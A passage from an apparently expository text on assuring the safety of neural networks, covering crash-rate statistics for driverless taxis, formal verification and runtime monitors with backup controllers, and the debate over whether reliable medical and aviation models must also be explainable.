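The data support much weaker conclusions about deaths. The published totals combine fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes, and the fleet had only about three in total, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Even if none of the three had been fatal, the 3/$p$ rule would put the upper limit on the death rate at about 1.1 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national human average that Kalra and Paddock used. That average also includes fast rural roads and freeways, whereas the benchmarks here cover only surface streets.

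The record also comes from particular places and versions of the system. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the taxis drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The human rate of serious crashes is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so the same car could compare better or worse with human drivers depending on where it operates. In July 2026 Waymo was preparing to launch driverless service in four more cities and was testing the newest generation of its system on a different vehicle. Strigini accepts that the calculation's usual assumption of an unchanging system and unchanging use is normally false. He defends the calculation as a best case, because a claim that fails even when all the past evidence is counted in full is certainly too optimistic.

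The crash rate describes a whole vehicle, including its sensors, maps and any conventional software, so it does not isolate the reliability of the neural networks. The record also did not exist when the first car went out without a driver. Waymo calls the data "retrospective validation" and bases its deployment decisions on a separate safety case.

At an assumed average of 25 miles per hour, the fleet's 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours. Even if nothing had gone wrong in that time, the record would only support a claim that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10 million per hour. That bound is nearly three times aviation's limit for hazardous failures and nearly 300 times its limit for catastrophic ones.

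### Proving a rule for every input

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang define formal verification of a network using a precondition, which describes a region of inputs, and a postcondition, which describes the acceptable outputs for that region. The verifier must prove that every input in the region gives an acceptable output, or find a counterexample. A verifier is sound if whatever it proves is true, and complete if it always reaches a verdict instead of returning "unknown".

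A very small network is enough to show how this works. It has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, both between 0 and 1. Its two hidden units use the function that replaces negative totals with zero, which engineers call ReLU:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

The task is to prove that $y$ is never negative. Testers could try a million inputs and find no negative value, but $y$ could still be negative in a small region between the inputs they tried.

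The proof method that needs the least computation carries a lower and an upper limit through the network. The sum $x_1+x_2$ lies between 0 and 2, so $h_1$ does too. The difference $x_1-x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 1. The smallest $h_1$ minus the largest $h_2$ is −1, and the largest $h_1$ minus the smallest $h_2$ is 2. This proves only that $y$ lies between −1 and 2, which does not settle the question.

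The limits are too loose because they combine situations that cannot occur together. For $h_1$ to be 0, both inputs must be 0, but for $h_2$ to be 1, $x_1$ must be 1.

Many verifiers reduce this problem by bounding each uncertain unit with straight lines, which preserve some of the connection between the units. Over the range from −1 to 1, the ReLU curve never rises above the line that joins its two ends, so $h_2 \le \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+\tfrac12$. Substituting this gives

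$$y \;\ge\; (x_1+x_2) - \tfrac12(x_1-x_2) - \tfrac12 \;=\; \tfrac12x_1 + \tfrac32x_2 - \tfrac12 \;\ge\; -\tfrac12$$

The lower limit has improved from −1 to −½, at little extra cost, but it still doesn't settle the matter.

Splitting the problem into two cases proves that $y$ is never negative. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, the second unit is on and $h_2 = x_1 - x_2$, so $y = (x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2) = 2x_2$, which is at least 0. If $x_1 < x_2$, the second unit is off and $h_2 = 0$, so $y = x_1+x_2$, which is also at least 0. These cases cover every possible input, so the proof is complete without interpreting what the units mean.

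### Why the number of cases grows

The one uncertain unit in this example produced two cases. If $k$ units can each be on or off within the region, there may be $2^k$ cases. Ten uncertain units give about a thousand, and 300 give about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

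Practical verifiers avoid checking most of the cases. The first unit in the example needed no split, because its total can't be negative anywhere in the region. The verifier can also stop splitting a branch once the bounds there are tight enough to prove the rule. Small regions help most, since fewer units can change state within them. A verifier may quickly prove a rule for tiny changes to one input yet fail to prove it over the whole operational design domain.

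The collision-avoidance networks of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, became the standard test of these methods. The 45 networks each have six layers of 50 units. According to *CertifAI* (2023), a presentation from the French research institute ANITI, they reduce the memory needed for the decision table from 4 gigabytes to 3 megabytes. Katz and colleagues built a verifier called Reluplex and used it to prove particular rules. For example, they proved that if an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges, the network never reports that the aircraft is clear of conflict. They also found counterexamples to some rules the networks should have obeyed.

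Researchers in Toulouse later tried to compare the networks with the table over the entire input space. They divided the space into boxes and tried to prove for each one that the network could make only decisions that the table also makes there. With the two aircraft speeds fixed, there were 304,000 boxes. Checking the original networks took five days, and they passed in 84% of the boxes. The researchers then trained replacements by a method that limits how fast the output can change. Checking these took 26 minutes, and they passed in 92%. With all five inputs free to vary, there were about 36 million boxes, and ANITI put the checking time at more than a year for the original networks and three days for the replacements, which passed in 93%. The way a network is trained can therefore determine whether it can be verified.

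Researchers have since applied verifiers to much larger networks. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared verifiers on common problems since 2020. Its benchmarks have grown from the ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines straight-line bounds with case splitting, won every year from 2021 to 2025. But for a network as large as VGG-16, verifiers are tested only on slight changes to individual photographs, a far smaller region than the complete range of inputs that the Toulouse researchers covered for ACAS Xu.

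### Properties that nobody can write down

The most serious limit on proof is the difficulty of defining correct behaviour precisely, which more computing power would not remove. To prove that a network recognises every pedestrian, someone must first state, as a formula over pixel values, which pictures contain a pedestrian. Nobody knows such a formula, and anyone who did could use it as the detector instead of the network.

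Verifiers therefore prove a substitute called local robustness. They take one picture $x$ that a person has labelled, and prove that the network assigns the same class to every picture within a distance $\varepsilon$ of it:

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert \le \varepsilon: \quad \text{class}(x') = \text{class}(x)$$

This is useful because it rules out adversarial examples near that picture, but it doesn't cover the next pedestrian, who wears different clothes and stands somewhere else. With the small values of $\varepsilon$ that verifiers usually handle, it doesn't even cover the same pedestrian one step later, because a single step changes many pixels by large amounts.

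Proof is much more useful when the rule to be proved comes from physics or an existing table. For example, Vidot's requirement that worse brakes never shorten the estimate involves 15 numbers with clear meanings, and a solver could check it over almost the whole domain.

Littlewood and Strigini stress that even a complete proof covers a formal description of a product and its surroundings, not the product in the real world. Some of the gaps between the two are small and measurable. For example, ANITI's tool for turning trained networks into aircraft code reproduces the original outputs to within about one part in a million. Other gaps depend on the environment, such as whether a sensor can deliver a combination of readings that the proof's precondition excludes. A cautious engineer assumes that the system fails whenever an assumption of the proof is false. If the inputs violate the precondition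 once in 10,000 hours, the proof alone cannot support a failure rate lower than that, and only observation can show how often these violations happen.

### Letting something simpler take over

Neither testing nor proof can usually show that a network is reliable enough for the most critical functions, so designers can try to reduce how much depends on it. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing systems so that software never needs ultra-high reliability. They cite the British nuclear industry, where draft guidelines at the time barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed higher reliability had to get it from separate protection.

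The usual arrangement for a complex controller has three parts. The network does the work in normal conditions, a monitor watches for danger, and a simple backup controller takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. An accident then requires the network and its protection to fail together:

$$P(\text{accident}) = P(\text{network errs}) \times P(\text{protection fails, given that the network has erred})$$

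If a network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and its protection misses one such error in 100,000, an error gets through once in a billion hours. Demonstrating the network's own error rate takes only about 30,000 hours of failure-free testing, which 100 units can complete in less than two weeks. A monitored network may therefore need less evidence, and a backup can lower the assurance level required of it.

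The difficult part is the condition "given that the network has erred". Multiplying two separately measured failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli show how much independence matters. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every output, and each is wrong once in a million runs. The majority will be wrong about 3 times in a trillion runs if their errors are independent, but may be wrong nearly as often as a single program if they tend to fail on the same inputs.

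Separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. In the best-known experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for all versions, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Fog, for instance, could make a camera-based network fail along with a monitor that uses the same camera.

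Measuring the protection directly would take as long as testing the whole system. Testers would need about 300,000 genuine network errors to show that the protection misses fewer than one in 100,000. At one error every 10,000 hours, collecting them would take 3 billion hours. Testers could produce artificial errors faster, but they would then have to argue that these resemble the real ones.

A better option is a backup simple enough to be entirely correct, which allows the network itself to stay opaque. Suppose the network fails once in 10,000 hours, and engineers can justify 99.999% confidence that the backup handles every input properly. Even if a faulty backup would fail every time the network does, the risk of both failing is at most one in a billion per hour. This bound holds whether or not the same inputs are hard for both. Testing alone can't provide that much confidence, so it has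 to come from a proof or from a design simple enough for people to check completely.

For ACAS Xu, for example, the Toulouse researchers proposed keeping the original table as a safety net where the network does not reproduce it well. The monitor only has to look up which box the current inputs fall into, which requires no judgement. Each box is covered by either a proof or the trusted table, and the aircraft has to carry much less than the whole table.

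### Monitors and uncertainty estimates

Few networks have a trusted table, so most monitors must estimate when something is wrong. Many look for inputs unlike the training data. ANITI argues that this is the wrong target, because a network may classify an unfamiliar picture correctly and a familiar one wrongly. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would therefore discard correct answers and let some wrong ones through. Trials on cars and drones confirmed that monitors built to detect unfamiliar inputs may not be the best at keeping the system safe. The same group criticises the common practice of scoring monitors across all possible alarm thresholds, since an installed monitor uses only one.

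A monitor can also use the network's own confidence if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of the outputs given 90% confidence are correct. Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that the image classifiers of the time were overconfident, and that dividing their scores by a single constant, fitted on separate examples, largely corrected this. Such a correction holds on average for inputs like those examples. Adversarial examples such as the altered panda show that a network can give high confidence to wrong outputs on other inputs.

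Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces the confidence score with a guarantee, and it works for any network, however opaque. For the braking network, an engineer could take 999 landings not used in training and record how far each estimate fell short of the physics model. The engineer then ranks the shortfalls from smallest to largest and adds the 990th to every future estimate. The shortfall for a new landing drawn from the same mix is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so the corrected estimate will be too short at most 1% of the time. Ducoffe's fixed shift is closely related to this method.

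The guarantee holds on average over all landings, so the estimate may fall short more often on the rare wet runway. With $n$ examples, the method also cannot guarantee a failure rate below $1/(n+1)$, so guaranteeing a rate of one in a billion takes about a billion examples.

Protection also depends on having a safe fallback. The emergency-landing drone that ANITI studied aborts its flight if it finds no suitable landing zone. A car can usually stop, though a sudden stop on a motorway is itself dangerous, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. A more sensitive monitor catches more errors but interrupts normal operation more often, and crews who see many false alarms may begin to ignore them. A pedestrian detector is especially hard to protect. A simple device that detected every pedestrian the network missed would make the network unnecessary, and a system that brakes whenever a laser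 scanner detects an object ahead will also brake for a drifting plastic bag.

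## If a model is reliable, why should it also be explainable?

Tests, proofs and backups can all work without anyone understanding the network. Some people think a network's makers have shown enough once it has passed every check of this kind. Others think somebody must still be able to find out why it produces its outputs. The two sides have argued mostly about medicine, where mistakes can kill, theory is often a poor guide, and doctors already use treatments that nobody fully understands.

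The case for explanation rests on five claims. A model can score well on tests for the wrong reasons, and models with equal scores can behave differently in use. Engineers need to know what caused a fault to repair it, investigators need to know what caused an accident, and people affected by a decision need grounds to contest it. These claims are largely true, but they justify requiring explainability only if an explanation would meet the need and nothing easier would.

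### A high score with a wrong basis

Test data usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same shortcuts, so testing on them cannot reveal whether a network relies on those shortcuts.

Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 chest X-rays of patients with COVID-19, hospital B supplies 1,000 of people without it, and a team sets aside 200 from each for testing. A network that recognises only the lettering on hospital A's images will classify all 400 test images correctly. At hospital C, where every image has the same lettering, it will give every patient the same answer.

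In 2020 researchers built many networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, often with data arranged much like this. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) audited the approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the published studies described how to build the networks but did not supply trained ones, so the auditors built a representative network and tested hundreds of versions of it.

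The networks did well on images withheld from the training source, but their accuracy fell by half on a second dataset, which stood in for new hospitals (Allen School, University of Washington, 2021). The auditors then trained networks on the second dataset. It seemed less likely to contain such shortcuts because its images all came from one region, but performance on outside images dropped in the same way.

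Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, recount how the auditors used explanation methods to find the cause. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, pointed to the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, the corners of the image and the diaphragm, sometimes instead of the lungs. The auditors also used a generative network to make negative images look positive and vice versa. The altered images usually fooled the audited networks, which confirmed that the altered features affected their outputs. Finally, swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size.

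The external test revealed that the networks had a fault, and the explanation methods helped to identify what it was. A hospital that only needed to decide whether to use these networks could have stopped after the external test.

But external tests catch only the shortcuts that vary between hospitals. The audit also found that the networks used the positioning of the patient's body, which was consistently related to the diagnosis in both datasets. Oh and Jin explain why collecting more data of the same kind can't expose a shortcut like this. If every available sick patient is positioned one way and every healthy patient another, a network that detects positioning and one that detects disease produce identical outputs and therefore identical scores. To tell the two networks apart, testers need an image of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, which they have to get by editing an image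 or finding a ward that positions everyone alike.

If an explanation reveals that the network relies on positioning, testers know which case to create. This is a good reason to want explanations even for a network with an excellent test record, provided that explanation methods can reveal shortcuts nobody suspected. Controlled experiments have cast doubt on whether they can.

Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data without explaining any model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks, called detectives, that each check a dataset for one shortcut. If a detective can tell positive from negative cases, the shortcut is present. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method is limited to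 shortcuts that somebody has already thought of, because each one needs its own detective.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Sometimes a shortcut is among the best predictors in the data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any network trained for accuracy on those pictures would tend to use the ink. The paper itself is about a different problem, underspecification, in which a training process can return many models that do equally well on withheld data, so arbitrary details determine which one the engineers get.

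The imagined data in which only heavy aircraft land on wet runways can illustrate this. Suppose also that no heavy aircraft lands on a dry one. At 70 metres per second, a wet runway adds about 817 metres to the stopping distance under the schoolbook formula. A small model estimates this extra distance from two inputs, each coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

$$\text{extra distance} = 817\,(a \cdot \text{wet} + b \cdot \text{heavy})$$

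The two inputs are always equal in the data, so the model is exactly right whenever $a + b = 1$. For the same reason, ordinary step-by-step training changes $a$ and $b$ by equal amounts, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. If training starts from $a = 0.3$ and $b = -0.1$, it ends at 0.7 and 0.3. If it starts from −0.3 and 0.3, it ends at 0.2 and 0.8. Both models get a perfect score on landings withheld from training, but when a light aircraft lands on a wet runway, the first adds 572 metres and the second adds 163.

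D'Amour and colleagues found similar effects in real networks. They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting values in the last stage of training. The copies varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. Chance would not readily explain the difference (p = 0.007), although there were only 287 images from that camera type. Ten copies of a skin-condition network also varied across skin types, but chance could account for most of that variation.

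Fifty copies of a classifier for everyday photographs averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the standard test gave almost no indication of its score on the pixelated photographs.

D'Amour and colleagues propose stress testing as a remedy. Testers compare results across groups of people, try new conditions such as an unfamiliar camera, or change one feature of an input and see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. These tests don't require interpreting the weights, so underspecification is mainly an argument for broader tests. Explanation has a smaller role. An engineer who could see the values of $a$ and $b$ in the braking example would know at once that neither model was acceptable and which was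 less bad.

Testing and explaining also overlap more than the dispute suggests. Swapping the markers on X-rays was a stress test, and its result helped explain the model's behavior.

### Repairs, accidents and appeals

An engineer who doesn't know the cause of a fault has to guess at the repair. In the X-ray audit, using data from a single region was a reasonable guess, but it didn't work. Changing the network's architecture made much less difference than changing the data. The auditors recommended that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, which removes the link between hospital and diagnosis. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* points out that adding more data without knowing what is wrong may not help.

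Still, the auditors had suspected the cause before they explained any network, because they knew where the images came from. Records of the data can sometimes serve the same purpose as an explanation. After any change, the engineers also have to retest the retrained network, since it may have replaced one shortcut with another.

Accident investigators need to know why a particular failure happened, and they can't learn that from a failure rate. Suppose a braking network with an excellent record underestimates the braking needed on one landing, and the aircraft leaves the runway. The cause might be a faulty sensor, a landing outside the operational design domain, or an error the network will repeat whenever a light aircraft lands in the rain. Only the last gives the airline a reason to withdraw the network from its whole fleet. If the aircraft recorded the inputs, investigators can run the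 network on them again and vary them one at a time. They need a faithful account of what produced the output, though they don't need to understand every weight.

People who want to contest a decision also need faithful explanations. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen distinguish the reasons that led to a decision from reasons that would justify it. They argue that post-hoc methods are supposed to reveal the first kind but provide at most the second. If a network diagnosed a patient from a marker on the X-ray, but the explanation mentioned a shadow on the lung, a doctor giving a second opinion would argue about the shadow instead of the marker.

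Some challenges, however, do not depend on the model's reasons. A laboratory test can show that a COVID-19 diagnosis is wrong even if no one knows how the network reached it. Reasons matter more when there is no independent check, or when the patient objects to the basis of the decision rather than its accuracy.

### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 against a general requirement that medical models be explainable. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and that they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Trials gave good enough evidence for these treatments, and theories have often been worse guides. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until trials showed that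 the theory was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although each had some theory behind it.

London concludes that where causal knowledge is this poor, evidence that a model works serves patients better than an account of how it works. Insisting on explanation can then lead to avoidable deaths. If 1,000 people in a screening programme have a disease, an opaque network that finds 95% of cases misses 50 of them, while a readable model that finds 90% misses 100. London also warns that readable models make it easier to mistake associations for causes, as with a pneumonia model in which asthma seemed to protect patients.

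He wants regulators to limit each model to the task for which there is evidence that it works. He also wants developers to validate it on several datasets, compare it with standard care in forward-looking trials that measure patients' health, and keep auditing it afterwards. A high score alone would therefore not be enough for doctors to trust a network. The X-ray networks would have failed the validation on several datasets.

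The comparison with drugs holds best for randomised trials. A trial can show whether a drug works even if nobody knows how, because random assignment spreads unknown influences roughly evenly between the groups. The same method would work just as well for a neural network that nobody can explain. A trial also measures what happens when real doctors use the product, including any who trust it too much or ignore it.

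Neural networks differ from medicines in several ways. Pills made to the same recipe contain the same molecule, so a trial of one batch also covers the next. The ten retinal networks were also made to the same recipe, but they behaved differently on images from a new camera. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues add in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (2021) that aspirin's mechanism stays the same over time, while many algorithms change as they receive new information.

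Even a network that never changes can become outdated. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of severe cancer. Five years later the factory has closed, but the network still overstates the danger, and patients have unnecessary operations. The error is hard to notice because a patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation looks like a success. They conclude that only randomised trials could reveal the problem. An explanation could help with less effort, because doctors who knew that the network used patients' addresses would have a reason to review it when the factory closed.

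London's argument also applies to some other industries better than others. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts understand the relevant causes well enough to justify a design from them. His premise that experts lack this understanding fails for stopping an aircraft, which is closer to engineering, but recognising a pedestrian is closer to medicine. His remedy of testing reliability empirically also requires failures frequent enough to count, so it can't show that a system meets aviation's strictest limits.

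### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, draw on the theory of knowledge to argue more generally that people are justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it, whether or not they can follow the process. On this view, a hospital could accept chemotherapy doses calculated by an opaque program because the program usually gets them right. They call this computational reliabilism and list four kinds of evidence for reliability: checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether the results survive changes in the model, the program's record of successes and failures, and expert judgement.

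They also think that explaining an opaque program merely moves the problem. If a second program produces a heat map meant to show how the first one works, anyone who trusts the heat map needs a reason to believe it is accurate. If the second program is opaque too, they need a third program to explain it, and so on.

This objection does not apply to a model that people can read directly, such as Rudin's three rules, because no second program is involved. It is also weaker than it looks against post-hoc methods. If a good record can justify trust in an opaque diagnostic program, it can also justify trust in an opaque explanation program. Engineers could test the explanation program on models whose workings they already know. The objection does show that someone has to test the program this way before relying on it.

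As Véliz and colleagues noticed, Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about transparency. They say computational reliabilism doesn't require it, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. In their 2021 reply to critics, *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma again present their view as an alternative that doesn't require opening the algorithm. They add that their list of evidence is open-ended and could include measures of a program's uncertainty.

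A bigger problem for safety is that their formal definition requires only that a reliable program's next results be more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable program that was right by luck. It doesn't specify how reliable a program must be to be reliable enough. A program's reliability can also vary with where it is used. Durán and Jongsma mention that IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, differed in reliability between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen.

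Believing a result is different from acting on it. If a program predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately, while another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both doctors can accept the prediction and put safety first. When a car brakes automatically, no person decides whether to act on each prediction, so its designers must decide in advance how many needless stops they will accept to avoid one collision.

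Véliz and colleagues worry that an opaque program can hide value judgements. A patient offered chemotherapy may be unable to find out whether the recommendation puts a longer life ahead of less pain. Durán and Jongsma answer that the real fault would be offering only one option. The program could rank several treatments, and the doctor could explain their risks without explaining the program. Although that helps, the ranking itself may favour survival over comfort, so the patient would also need to know what goal the program was trained to pursue. Its developers can disclose that goal without interpreting the program's weights.

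### Other ways to reach the same ends

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether opacity is the right problem to solve. She argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can determine whether a given technical feature provides it. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination, and that treating it as the goal discourages them from looking for other means.

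Testing for discrimination supports her case. Testers can find out whether a skin-condition network works worse for some patients by comparing its error rates across skin types, as D'Amour and colleagues did. Reading the network's weights would be harder and might not answer the question. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly treats opacity in medicine as a problem only to the extent that it threatens efforts to make models work beyond the data they learned from or to help doctors make good decisions with them.

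Krishnan's complaint about vagueness is less damaging. "Failure" is also vague until engineers define it for a braking system, and they can define just as precisely which facts about a model an explanation must get right. Her argument about ends and means has to be judged separately for each purpose, because there may be an alternative to explanation for addressing discrimination but none for investigating accidents. Testers trying to find an unsuspected shortcut that all the data share can't construct a case that reveals it until they have some clue what to look for.

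### A faithful explanation of a reliable model

Suppose now that the dispute is over because someone has produced both things, a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it. Oh and Jin argue that these still don't show that the model works as the phenomenon works. Write $f$ for the real process, $h$ for the model and $g$ for the explanation:

$$f \;\longleftarrow\; h \;\longleftarrow\; g$$

Reliability measures how closely the outputs of $h$ match those of $f$, and faithfulness measures how closely $g$ matches $h$. Neither depends on how $f$ produces its outputs, so even perfect reliability and faithfulness would not reveal that process.

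In their limiting case, two models agree with the phenomenon on every possible input, but only one uses the same internal steps as the phenomenon. In the braking task, one program might calculate forces on the wheels, while another looks up the answer in an enormous table. Both are perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation, but only the first program's explanation describes how an aircraft stops. Someone with only one of the programs couldn't tell from its reliability and explanation whether it used the same steps as the phenomenon.

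One possible reply is that engineers can build knowledge of the phenomenon into the model. Gauffriau and colleagues did something like this by designing braking networks whose output never falls as an input rises. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of such a model can describe part of the phenomenon, but only because engineers built that part in.

Their argument is aimed at science, where researchers use explanations of models to learn how nature works. They allow that such explanations can suggest hypotheses to test by other means, and they agree with reliabilists that accuracy is enough for prediction. So their limiting case poses no safety problem, because a crew whose table always gives the right distance doesn't need to know the forces.

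The argument matters for safety because testers can only establish agreement on the inputs they have tried. A saliency map highlights a side marker in the same way as a patch of diseased lung, and only somebody who knows what COVID-19 does to lungs can tell which will still indicate the disease at the next hospital. Explanations are therefore easiest to judge where people already understand the task, as with braking. In the parts of medicine that London describes, people lack that understanding, so a reviewer may learn exactly what a network relies on and still not know whether to worry.

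### Which purposes need an explanation

The need for an explanation depends on what someone wants to do with it:

| Purpose | Is an explanation needed? | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a fixed model whose failures are frequent enough to count | No | Trials under the conditions of use |
| Checking that a model works for different groups of people | No | Separate results for each group |
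| Finding shortcuts that all the available data share | Useful | Specially constructed test cases |
| Choosing between models with equal scores | Useful | Stress tests |
| Repairing a fault | Useful | Records of the data, and new tests afterwards |
| Noticing when old evidence no longer applies | Useful | Continued monitoring and trials |
| Establishing why an accident happened | Yes, a faithful one | Recorded inputs |
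| Contesting the basis of a decision | Yes, a faithful one | Disclosure of the goal the developers chose |
| Claiming that a model has found a real mechanism | Yes, a faithful one | Independent evidence about the phenomenon |

When a function may fail at most once in a billion hours, it isn't practical to run enough trials to show that a network meets that limit. An explanation can't replace the missing trials because it doesn't provide a failure rate. It may reveal a fault that disqualifies the network, but finding no fault isn't enough for approval.

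## What makes a model explainable by design, and what does that cost?

An intrinsically explainable model may present people with rules, points, curves, comparisons with familiar examples, or scores for named concepts, depending on its design.

### Rules and points

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a program checks in order, stopping at the first one that fits. Rudin's list for rearrest predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

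This looks like a rule of thumb, but an algorithm called CORELS found it in court data from Florida by minimising

$$\text{fraction of people misclassified} \;+\; \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

The constant λ sets the penalty for each rule in the list. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1% of the predictions on the training data, or predictions for 70 people in a dataset of 7,000. Older methods add one condition at a time and may end up with 200 conditions where five would be enough. CORELS finds the best list under this formula, and uses mathematical proofs to rule out most candidates without trying them. The search took less than a minute.

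A scoring system adds up whole-number points. Doctors judge the severity of pneumonia with one called CURB-65, which gives a point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. Such systems are easy to use but hard to build. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months on a score, adding and removing variables by hand. Fitting ordinary weights and then rounding them tends to work badly, because two weights of 0.4 both round to zero even though together they contribute 0.8. A program called RiskSLIM instead searches for whole-number weights between −10 and 10 and penalizes each one that isn't zero.

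### One curve per feature

CURB-65 treats a patient of 64 differently from one of 65, and a patient of 65 the same as one of 95. A generalised additive model avoids such jumps by replacing each feature's points with a curve. It predicts the log-odds of an outcome, which is the logarithm of the probability $p$ that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

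Here $\beta_0$ is a baseline and each $f_i$ is a curve that training fits to the data. Because the model only adds the curves together, a reader can plot any one of them to see its feature's full effect on the log-odds, whatever values the other features take.

This property is also a limitation, because the effect of one feature can't depend on another. A wet runway, for instance, adds more metres to the stopping distance of a fast aircraft than of a slow one. Designers can add terms for pairs of features, and readers can view each term as a coloured map. But designers have to limit the number of pairs they include, since 46 features form 1,035 pairs.

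### The asthma term

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat those at low risk at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another program, which learned rules from the same data, produced a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used it to send these patients home would have denied them the care that lowered their risk.

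The researchers had to assume that the network had learned the same pattern, and they couldn't tell what else it had learned, so they decided not to use it on patients. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with additive models and could see the asthma effect as one term of the sum. London cites this case as a warning about readable models.

The following numbers are invented, but they show how a reader would find and repair the fault. Suppose the model gives one patient these terms:

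| Term | Contribution to the log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −3.0 |
| Advanced age | +1.2 |
| Fast breathing | +0.8 |
| Asthma | −0.5 |
| Total | −1.5 |

A total of −1.5 corresponds to a risk of

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.5}} = 18.2\%$$

A doctor reading the table would notice the minus sign beside asthma and ask why a lung disease would lower the risk. Once the doctor knows the reason, an engineer can set the term to zero, which raises the total to −1.0 and the risk to 26.9%. Predictions for patients without asthma stay the same. In a neural network, no single number represents the effect of asthma, so an engineer can't make the equivalent edit.

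Choosing zero is itself a judgement. The data can't show how dangerous asthma is without intensive care, because nearly all of these patients received it. If doctors believed the true term was +0.5 and used that instead, the model would predict a risk of 37.8%. The repair would also probably lower the model's score on an ordinary accuracy test with data from the same hospitals, where patients with asthma still do well.

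Overlapping features make editing harder. In the imagined data where only heavy aircraft land on wet runways, one model assigned 70% of the extra stopping distance to the wet runway and 30% to the weight. An engineer could easily see the fault, but deleting the weight term would leave 572 extra metres on a wet runway instead of 817, so the remaining term would have to be refitted. Deleting a feature before training is risky too, because the model may recover its effect from a related one. A pneumonia model trained without the asthma column could use inhaler prescriptions instead.

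### Familiar examples and named concepts

None of these designs works directly on photographs, because a rule about one pixel's brightness means nothing to a reader. Designers instead let an ordinary network process the image and place a readable layer near the end of that network.

A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. Rudin describes one that identifies birds. During training, it selects typical parts of each species as prototypes, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then scores how closely parts of a new photograph resemble each prototype, and the weighted sum of these scores determines the species. The user sees which part of the photograph matched which prototype.

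Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications*, use this formula for the similarity:

$$s = \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

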